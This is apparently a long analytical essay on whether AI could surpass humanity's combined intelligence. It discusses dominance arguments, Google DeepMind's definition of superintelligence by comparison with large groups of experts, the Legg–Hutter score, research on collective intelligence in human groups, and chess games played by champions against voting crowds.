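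Musk has worded his forecasts in ways that have different meanings. The word "sum", which he used in June 2026, matches the reading in the first row of the table. What all humans "can do combined" is closest to the union, and humanity "collectively" suggests an organisation. A machine could fulfil one of these forecasts years before another.

### The objection that human intelligence is social

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger (2026) argue that most such comparisons compare AI with the wrong thing. They observe that researchers usually measure AI against one person who writes an essay, sits an exam or diagnoses a disease, but people achieve little alone. Scientists rely on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and they think in a language that many generations made. Groups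 can outperform their most capable members when they are diverse and communicate well. On this view, human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and it is a category error to treat it and AI as competing on the same terms.

The first part of the argument is right. In the worked example, a machine that scores seven beats each of the three people but still falls short of what they can do between them. The point about variety also has merit. According to the paper, about 80 per cent of online content is in just ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000. A model trained on online text may therefore lack much that somebody knows, and on the union reading all of that knowledge counts toward the human total.

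It is harder to accept that no comparison is possible. A student sitting an exam learned its language and mathematics from other people, and so, through their writings, did the AI. If we can compare two students despite this social origin, it is hard to see why we can't compare a student with a machine. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also write that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. By September 2026, however, CBS News was describing AI agents that work collaboratively. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who doubts that current AI is anywhere near people's general capabilities, told CBS News that developers had concentrated on systems of several agents that communicate. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger might answer, correctly, that exchanging messages is not the same as forming social bonds. But whether a team of programs solves more problems than a team of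 people does not depend on whether the programs form such bonds.

Anyone who says that AI surpasses human intelligence should still compare it with people who work together and use their usual methods.

### Being better at nearly everything

One competitor can be judged superior to another without a common scale, which removes part of the difficulty with summing intelligence. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two siblings. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, nobody can say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart.

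In its strict form, this is an argument from dominance. One competitor dominates another if it does at least as well at every task and better at some. Establishing dominance requires only ranking the competitors on each task, without a unit of intelligence, weights for the tasks or a total score. Dominance also meets an objection from Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, who is quoted in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*. Cho said that intelligence has many dimensions, that an AI is one dot in that space, and that it is silly to ask whether it is smarter or dumber than any other dot. That may be true for most pairs of dots, but if one dot lies further out than another along every dimension, it ranks higher however many dimensions there are.

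Neither sibling strictly dominates the other, because each is better at something, and the same is true of people and machines so far. On 22 November 2026, Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived, two days after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude (El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026)). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do. Other users objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026)). These are fair replies about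 driving, but they don't address LeCun's point about robots, and one such exception is enough to rule out strict dominance.

One response is to shorten the list of tasks. The petition that Tegmark's institute published covers only cognitive tasks, and in August 2026 Musk limited another forecast to digital work that does not require "shaping atoms", in a post that Marcus reproduces. Another response is to allow a few exceptions and say "nearly everything", as in the case of the siblings. But then someone has to count the tasks, and the count depends on how finely they are divided. Writing novels could count as one skill or as many, including plot, dialogue and pacing. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page aims to judge AI's practical impact, and for that purpose it has a better argument, that it is enough for AI to surpass people at skills of immense practical importance. This again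 requires a judgement about weights, but a rough one on which people with different values might agree.

A machine that did dominate every individual, however, would also match people combined on several readings of that phrase, and no sum would be needed to show it. In the example, a machine that solves problems 1 to 7 dominates Ann but not Ben or Cal, who both solve problem 8. To dominate all three, it has to solve problems 1 to 8, which are exactly the problems in the union. In general, a machine that is at least as good at each task as the best person at that task can do everything that at least one person can do. It therefore also matches the average, the best individual and, on problems with right and wrong answers, the majority.

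The result depends on comparing the people and the machine on each problem, but test results usually give only a total score or the winner of a game. By total score, a machine that scores seven beats Ann, Ben and Cal individually, but it ties with their majority vote and loses to their union. Beating individuals on whole exams or games is therefore weaker evidence about the group than it appears.

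A machine that dominates every individual also does not necessarily outperform them combined on additive work. A machine that translates a hundred times faster than any person translates fewer pages in a day than a thousand translators. Its owners could run more copies, but the result would then depend on how many they can afford. An organisation can also outperform a machine that dominates each of its members. A machine that solves only problems 1 to 8 dominates Ann, Ben and Cal separately, but would lose to the three of them if they combined their knowledge and solved problem 9.

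To close that gap, a defender of the dominance argument can require the machine to beat groups too. The logic stays the same, and the argument still doesn't need a scale. But the evidence has to come from contests against groups that are allowed to organise themselves, with time to prepare and their usual tools. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so in practice the opponents would be the best teams anyone can assemble for each task.

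## Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence by comparison with groups of experts

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The paper discusses what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system roughly as intelligent as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its definition of ASI draws on a formula for intelligence that two of its fourteen authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007.

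### From one clever person to groups

Earlier definitions mostly measured the machine against individuals. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine could design better than any single engineer at a company and still not match the company as a whole, so Good's argument requires a machine that can outperform the design team, either alone or as many copies.

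The philosopher Nick Bostrom first used a similar standard in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which required a superintelligence to vastly outperform "the best human brains" in practically every field. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) quotes his later definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Here "humans" could mean one person or many. Sotos contrasts such an intellect with "savant" software, which far exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are savants. In Sotos's illustration, a superintelligence beats people in 17 domains out of 20 and a savant beats them in two, so "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

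*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book describes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its builders can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster.

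These forms differ in how they compare with a group of people. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person can do about as much translation in a day as a thousand translators. It has a large advantage over a thousand mathematicians on a long proof in which every step depends on the one before, because they can't divide the proof among themselves. The quality form depends on a time limit, implied by the words "in practice", because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could carry out the steps of any computer program.

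Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence must far outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. If companies and scientific communities count as cognitive systems, this makes groups the standard. Other works make the comparison with groups explicit. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole", and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. Neither phrase specifies how the people would organise themselves, how long they would have, or which tools they could use.

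### The five levels of AGI

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely used classification of AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. Its percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a program that writes English would be compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English.

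| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
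| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of people | AlphaFold (protein shapes), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) |

Morris and colleagues define superintelligence, level 5 on their scale for general systems, as outperforming every person across many different tasks. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 of the same scale.

Percentiles rank individuals, so a system reaches the top level by outperforming every person individually. The scale has no higher level and, like IQ, doesn't measure how far ahead the top scorer is. A system slightly better than the best person at each task therefore gets the same level as one that outperforms a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues set their own threshold near this top level but compare the system with large groups of experts instead of individuals.

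The classification has only two values for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since generally intelligent people also fail at some tasks.

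The Google DeepMind researchers left open a third question, whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. This matters a great deal when the comparison is with a group. They suggested deciding case by case. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative.

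### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually every task. The group works on each task for ten years, using the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. The machine must also take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of 40,000 would put in 400,000 working years, and the machine would have to do better within one year. Genewein and colleagues offer these figures as a rough guide to the standard, not an exact boundary.

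A group of 40,000 experts is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. This sets the standard well above any single genius or laboratory, though the group is still only one in 200,000 of the people alive. The experts can come from anywhere in the world. According to a footnote, the machine competes with the best result they could achieve, whether it comes from one individual or a team of the ideal size. For example, if ten of the experts would do better without the rest, the machine has to beat those ten.

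The definition requires the group to be well coordinated, which removes the losses from faulty process that Steiner described. A machine therefore can't qualify just because the people in the group quarrelled or did the same work twice. But this makes the group hypothetical, since no real group of that size works without such losses.

Ten years gives the experts time to run experiments, train newcomers and recover from mistakes, so a machine can't win merely because the test was too short for them. They can also all concentrate on a single problem, which the researchers in a real field rarely do. The machine has to win on virtually all tasks, while a different team of experts can presumably take on each one.

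The definition specifies the year 2010 because better technology and education keep increasing what people can do. Without a fixed date, people could, in the extreme case, meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever count as superior to them. Genewein and colleagues judge that the group of experts could not build a superintelligence in ten years with the technology of 2010. This engineering judgement depends on the limits on time and numbers as well as on the date, since the group might succeed if it had a century.

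The 2010 date still allows the group to use or build narrower AI. Chess engines stronger than any person already existed in 2010. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, in 2020, so a large group that had worked on nothing else since 2010 might well have built something similar. To count as superintelligent in those areas, a machine has to beat people who have such programs.

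Speed is the hardest condition to meet across all tasks. It excludes a system that matches the group's results but works no faster. But Genewein and colleagues also list real time as a limit on any superintelligence, because some experiments cannot be simulated precisely enough and have to be run. If doctors have to follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug is safe, a machine cannot finish the work in one. Such tasks have to count among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

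The definition doesn't limit the size of the machine. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence qualifies. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system doesn't make any of them more intelligent, but that a large organisation of copies might still be far more capable than a single copy.

A machine could pass this threshold without exceeding the sum of human intelligence in Musk's sense. On additive work such as translation, it could outdo 40,000 experts and still lose to eight billion people. But a few billion more people might add very little on a difficult proof.

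### When adding people makes no difference

Genewein and colleagues also considered a different definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". It avoids the problem of people who build a superintelligence and then use it, without any need to freeze technology at a date. What matters is whether people who work with the system ever improve on its answers. (Teams of people and engines have put this to the test in chess.)

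Suppose a machine solves 90 problems out of 100, and a group of experts solves 60, including five that the machine misses. The machine beats the group, but together they solve 95, so the experts are not obsolete.

The authors give two reasons for setting this definition aside. It sets a higher standard, possibly a much higher one, because people who work with a powerful AI may become much more capable themselves. It also wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed, when they would still have to put the system to uses they find worthwhile. The second reason is an objection to the name, so a different name would resolve it. The first is right in most cases but not all. If a machine solved exactly the same 60 problems as the experts, adding the experts would change nothing, yet the machine would not have outperformed them.

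The rejected definition is more useful in one respect, because researchers can test it with real people. They can give some problems to the system alone and similar ones to the system working with a team, then compare the results.

### The Legg–Hutter score

The threshold compares a machine with a group without giving either a numerical score. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score for a scale that runs from the simplest programs to the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter introduced the score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they surveyed many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

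An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or a puzzle. On each turn, the environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

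The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score.
- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, including its rewards and therefore its goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
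- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. A test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

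By this measure Deep Blue has a very low score. It excels at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter reason that a very basic learning program, which only records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run, has the highest possible score by definition.

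The formula depends only on an agent's actions, so a team of experts can count as one agent with its own score. Adding up the members' scores would be a mistake, because the weights total at most 1 and no agent can score more than that. If the average person scored one ten-millionth, the scores of eight billion people would add up to 800, which not even AIXI could exceed.

The score also doesn't measure speed. The agent and environment take untimed turns, so an agent that chooses the same actions ten times faster gets the same score. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would get the same score as the person it resembles, and the tenfold speed-up in the experts' threshold would not affect the score.

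### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Take three tasks with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25, 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031 and 2^(−10) ≈ 0.001. A specialist that is perfect at the second task and useless at the others scores 0.031. A generalist that earns half the possible reward on each task scores

0.5 × (0.25 + 0.031 + 0.001) ≈ 0.141,

more than four times as much.

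Now choose another reference machine, one with a built-in command for the second task, in the way that a programming language might have a command that starts a game of chess. The shortest description of that task shrinks to 1 bit, and its weight rises to 0.5. The specialist now scores 0.5, and the generalist scores

0.5 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.001) ≈ 0.376.

The order has reversed, although both agents behave exactly as before. As with the sums of Elo ratings, the result depended on a convention.

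Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem and offer a partial defence. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the reference machine raises a task's complexity by at most the length of that program, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But in the example, a difference of only 4 bits multiplied the second task's weight by 16, and a translating program could be much longer than that. Legg and Hutter also expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents that cope with many environments. The example partly supports this, since the generalist's score less than triples while the specialist's grows sixteenfold.

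One remedy, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up, is to pick the simplest reference machine, perhaps the one with the fewest internal states. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had found no elegant way to decide which machine is simplest. The choice of machine makes no difference when one agent dominates another, because the dominant agent scores at least as high under any weights.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also argues that the weights make the score favour agents that do well in simple environments. On its account, environments of up to 100 bits determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex. This may overstate the effect, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight but also allows up to twice as many environments. The objection still holds for any single complex task. In the example, an agent that went from useless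 to perfect at the third task would gain only 0.001.

### Why nobody can run the comparison

No program can calculate the score, because it depends on finding the shortest description of an environment. That requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and what they produce, and no general method can tell whether a program will stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

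Legg and Hutter suggested an approximation that generates environments at random, tests an agent in each, and weights the results by the length of the program that describes the environment. Another approximation replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test did this for letter sequences. One easy item is a, d, g, j, for which the answer is m. People have taken the C-Test, with plausible results, but it covers only predicting and completing sequences, and the test-taker's answers never affect what comes next.

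Nobody knows what the full score of even one person would be. Legg and Hutter thought people would exploit the structure of very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. They wondered whether a person's score might be "not that high" compared with those of some learning algorithms.

The experts' threshold also lacks a direct measurement of human performance. Applying it as written would require tens of thousands of experts to work on each task for ten years, without knowledge of anything invented since 2010. Problems that a whole field has worked on for decades provide a partial substitute. When an AI system solves one, as has now happened in mathematics, it has beaten something like the group in the definition. However, this is evidence about only one problem, and the definition covers virtually all of them.

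Genewein and colleagues accept that the score is incomputable and that the choice of reference machine can matter in practice. They reply that their use of the score is "not literal" and that it serves as formal grounding for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and for thinking about what happens as one judges systems on ever larger classes of tasks. They add that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad can limit the set to tasks of current or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI.

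This reply is fair about the threshold, which makes sense without the formula. It is less convincing about their assumption that AGI and ASI differ significantly in Legg–Hutter score. The threshold concerns problems that would occupy a research field for a decade, but the formula gives almost no weight to any one problem that is complex to describe. A system could become able to solve many such problems with almost no change in its score.

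## Experiments that gave groups of people intelligence tests

Nobody can have 40,000 experts work together for ten years to measure what a machine would have to beat, but psychologists have tested groups of two to five people for a few hours. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a counterpart of g. They tested 699 people in groups and found that groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. They attributed this to a factor they called collective intelligence, or c, which was only weakly related to the intelligence of the individual members. Other psychologists have disputed both findings.

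### How Woolley and colleagues measured c

In the first study, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to 40 groups of three and had them work for up to five hours. Everyone first took an intelligence test alone. Each group then brainstormed uses for a brick, solved puzzles that showed a pattern with a missing piece, reasoned about a moral dilemma, planned a shopping trip in a shared car, and typed a difficult text into a shared document. The researchers chose these tasks to cover different ways of working together. Planning the shopping trip, for example, required negotiation because members wanted different items.

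The correlations between the five tasks were positive for all ten pairs. They ranged from 0.12, between brainstorming and moral reasoning, to 0.50, between the visual puzzles and typing, and averaged 0.28. Factor analysis gave each task's correlation with c. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variation in groups' scores on the task that c accounts for. For the puzzles the correlation was 0.86, so the share is 74 per cent. It is 64 per cent for typing, 44 for the shopping trip, 18 for moral reasoning and 14 for brainstorming.

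The average of those five shares is 43 per cent, the study's headline figure. The next factor accounted for 18 per cent. Woolley and colleagues noted that g typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent in tests of individuals, so c looked comparable. But this method gives the first factor at least 20 per cent even when five tasks have nothing in common. A stricter method, which excludes variation specific to a single task, put c's share at 31 per cent.

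Woolley and colleagues had each group play draughts against a computer to see whether c predicted anything else. The groups' c scores correlated with their draughts results at 0.52. The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the most intelligent member's, and with 40 groups neither of these is distinguishable from zero.

The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks, and c accounted for 44 per cent of the variance. The final task was an architectural design problem. When 63 people did it alone, their intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33. When groups did it, the members' average intelligence was not a significant predictor, but c was.

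Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the highest individual score. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with social sensitivity, which Woolley and colleagues measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also had higher c, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Among groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, c was lower where a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

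Assigning people at random to groups of three made it harder to detect an effect of individual intelligence. Clever and less clever members partly offset each other, so the groups' averages vary less than individual scores. The standard deviation of individual IQ is 15, but that of the groups' averages is only 15/√3, or about 9.

### The dispute over members' intelligence

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six sets of results from 487 groups and concluded that no general factor explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. One result from the first study supports this, since c accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation in brainstorming scores. They also suspected that differences in effort had inflated the correlations, because a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018),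 in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about the tasks and that the data did not support their suspicion about effort. The 2010 results favour the reply on effort, because motivation did not predict c.

Bates and Gupta (2016) made a more damaging objection in *Smart groups of smart people*. They tested 312 people in Britain and India on similar tasks and did find a common factor, which accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. But individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups on that factor, and effectively all of them in a model that combined two of their three studies. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a difference, and skill at the eyes test helped only with a word-completion task.

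Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation instead of 80. Bates and Gupta attribute part of the disagreement to statistics, because their models separate a general group ability from whatever affects a single task. Such models also strengthen correlations by removing random error. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even if half the variation in both measures were noise, correcting for it would only raise 0.15 to 0.30, or 9 per cent. Either the two teams' groups differed in some other way, or one of the estimates is badly off, which is quite possible when a study has 26 or 40 groups.

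Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed the work up to 2019 and found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce c had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. When they pooled the results, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task, and the members' average IQ at only 0.06. This difference is weak evidence for c, because the figure for IQ came from just five samples and about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Earlier meta-analyses, which did not involve c, had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. On those figures, giving a group its own intelligence test predicts its work about as well as averaging its members' IQs.

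The most extensive defence of c appeared a month later. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variance on average. How the members collaborated predicted c best, followed by their individual skill and then the composition of the group. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, described collaboration as about twice as important as skill.

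These numbers are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But they don't rebut the results of the independent replications, because all 22 studies were the team's own. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, call this a major limitation. In their own study of 85 Australian students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled the distinction psychologists make between an individual's ability to reason about new problems and their use of acquired knowledge.

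The newest studies reduce the disagreement somewhat. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs of students on problems with a single correct answer. A single factor fitted the pairs' scores, and it correlated at 0.65 with the partners' individual intelligence. Social sensitivity also helped, but equal turn-taking did not. About a third of the pairs performed well above the level of individuals. These pairs took turns less equally than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the partner who knew more talked more. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) re-examined the 22 studies and found strong support for a hierarchy with three factors: memory, attention and reasoning.

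Much of the dispute may therefore come from the choice of tasks. As one would expect, members' IQs matter more when the group takes a reasoning test than when it has to agree on a shopping trip. Some groups do seem to perform better than others across a range of tasks. But when other researchers tested the stronger claim, that a group's intelligence barely depends on its members' intelligence, their results did not support it.

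### Process loss

In Steiner's formula, a group's performance equals its potential minus the losses from faulty process, so using the formula requires an estimate of the potential. For questions with right answers, one simple estimate is the chance that at least one member answers correctly. If two partners each answer correctly with probability p, independently of each other, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)². With p = 0.48, it is 1 − 0.52², or about 0.73.

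Blanchard and colleagues report how often students were right alone and in pairs, which allows a rough comparison. The middle column below comes from the formula and the other two from the experiment.

| Test | One person alone | At least one of two | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick arithmetic questions | 48% | 73% | 70% |
| Choosing a product by stated rules | 58% | 83% | 74% |
| Visual puzzles | 69% | 90% | 80% |
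| Geography, two options per question | 71% | 92% | 75% |

Pairs did better than the average individual on every test, but on geography they gained only 4 points of a possible 21. Pairs probably gain more when one partner can show the other that an answer is right. In one of the arithmetic questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but once one partner suggests 5 cents, the other can quickly check it. On the geography test, a student who believes that New South Wales has more people than Victoria can't prove it to a partner, and may have guessed.

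The middle column is somewhat too high, because partners tend to fail at the same hard questions. On every test in the table except the visual puzzles, both partners had just tried the questions alone before answering them as a pair, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering their answers rather than from teamwork.

Older experiments are similarly hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) surveys several, including one from 1932 in which Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved them much more often. But suppose one person in five can solve a given puzzle. A random group of four then has a 59 per cent chance of including someone who can (1 − 0.8⁴), so it will solve the puzzle about three times as often as an individual, even if the other members do nothing but agree.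 As AI Impacts describes them, the experiments in the survey test only whether groups beat the average individual, which is a much lower standard than beating their own best member.

Shaw did find some evidence of real cooperation. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them, a check that people working alone don't have.

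Taylor and Faust found a clearer sign of process loss in 1952, when they had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of Twenty Questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Since the best of four people is on average better than the best of two, the larger groups must have lost some of that advantage, unless the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Four people also use twice as much working time as two.

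### What more people add

These experiments don't measure the intelligence of humanity as a whole, because c, like g, gives only relative standings, not a total. In the second study of 2010, which used groups of two to five people, Woolley and colleagues adjusted for group size when they used c to predict the design results. They wanted to know what made one group better than another apart from its size, but size is central to the question of what eight billion people can do.

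Suppose that a group always performs exactly as well as its best member, and that its members are drawn at random from a population with an average IQ of 100. The best member's IQ would then average about 108 in a group of two, 115 in a group of four, 149 in a group of a thousand, and 173 in a group of a million. The first thousand people raise the result by 49 points, and the next 999,000 by only 24. If humanity's combined intelligence worked like this, most of the population would add almost nothing to it.

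Real groups can do worse than this model because of process loss, which is likely to increase with size. Five people form ten pairs who might need to talk, while the 40,000 experts in Google DeepMind's comparison form about 800 million. Groups can also do better than the model, because members who know different things can divide the work. How well this works depends on how much the parts depend on each other. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes three degrees of dependence. Contributors to an edited book can write their chapters with almost no contact. On an assembly line, each worker needs the previous one to have finished. In the closest kind of teamwork, such as solving a complex problem by combining what several people know, nobody can trace the final product back to one member's contribution. A million people can work like the book's contributors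 without much loss, but there is little reason to expect a conversation that works for five people to work for a million.

The experiments also provide little evidence yet about groups that include AI. Woolley suggests that AI could help members with different styles of thinking understand each other, for example by turning one person's long written plan into a diagram for another. Such a group could take the tests, since they score only what the group produces. But a language model can retype a text in seconds and list a hundred uses for a brick. If every group had one and relied on it, they would all get nearly the same scores, and c would disappear no matter how much each group could do. In the same way, g would disappear among identical geniuses.

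### Firms and scientific fields as superhuman intelligences

Organisations are the closest examples of large groups that have been free to develop their own ways of working. AI Impacts treats them as possible existing examples of superhuman intelligence. Some of its examples only add up individual work, such as ten therapists who can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital is a better example, because it can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Its specialists can each learn part of a field that would take one person several lifetimes to learn in full, an advantage that a five-hour test of people who start as strangers can't measure.

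A comment under the AI Impacts page objects that corporations are not superintelligences because outsiders can see their mistakes. The commenter argues that when a strong chess program makes a move that looks wrong to a human player, the player should assume the move is good for a reason they missed. Outsiders don't have to assume this about a corporation's decisions. A corporation's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had already recognised the mistake. They had no way to profit from correcting it, so it could continue for years.

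Another commenter replied that this kind of superiority is relative, since a corporation may seem unintelligent compared with a market, but a market combines the judgement of many more people. The share-price example supports this, because the investors who noticed the mistake are themselves a large group. Their judgement about one executive doesn't show that any of them could run the company. Meeting the objection would also take more than outperforming individual people. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that no individual could, even while it keeps a bad chief executive.

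Even so, the objection identifies a real weakness. If outsiders, and presumably many employees, can see what a company is doing wrong, the company is not using everything that people around it know. This is the same process loss that occurs in groups of students, although a company has far more at stake. An AI system that outperforms a company has therefore beaten what the company's people actually achieve together, which may be well below what they could achieve if they were better organised.

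Unlike a firm, a scientific field has nobody managing it as a whole. Researchers work in separate teams, publish their results, and look for errors in each other's work, much as the members of Shaw's groups did. They also build on the work of people they never met, including earlier generations, so a field's achievements depend on its history as well as its current size. A third comment on the AI Impacts page proposes that AI should have to outperform all the human science of the last hundred years, perhaps by working 10 to 100 times faster. Google DeepMind's definition also suggests a speed of 10 times, but the group in the comment is far larger and has had ten times as long.

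## Chess champions against crowds of voters

Several leading chess players have each played a game over the internet against a crowd of volunteers who voted on every move. These games come closest to measuring combined human skill because hundreds or thousands of people worked on one task with a clear result, and computers can now identify many of the mistakes.

On 26 August 1996, Anatoly Karpov, who held one of two rival world titles, played an early game of this kind against "the World", meaning anyone with internet access. Voters had ten minutes to send in a move, and a computer played the most popular one. About 250 people voted on each move, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996), and the World resigned after 32 moves and four and a half hours.

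### Kasparov versus the World

Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player of the time, played the World on a Microsoft website from 21 June to 22 October 1999. Kasparov played White and moved every 48 hours. The World chose its replies by plurality vote, playing the move with the most votes even if it had no majority. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the whole game, but only about 5,000 voted on a typical move.

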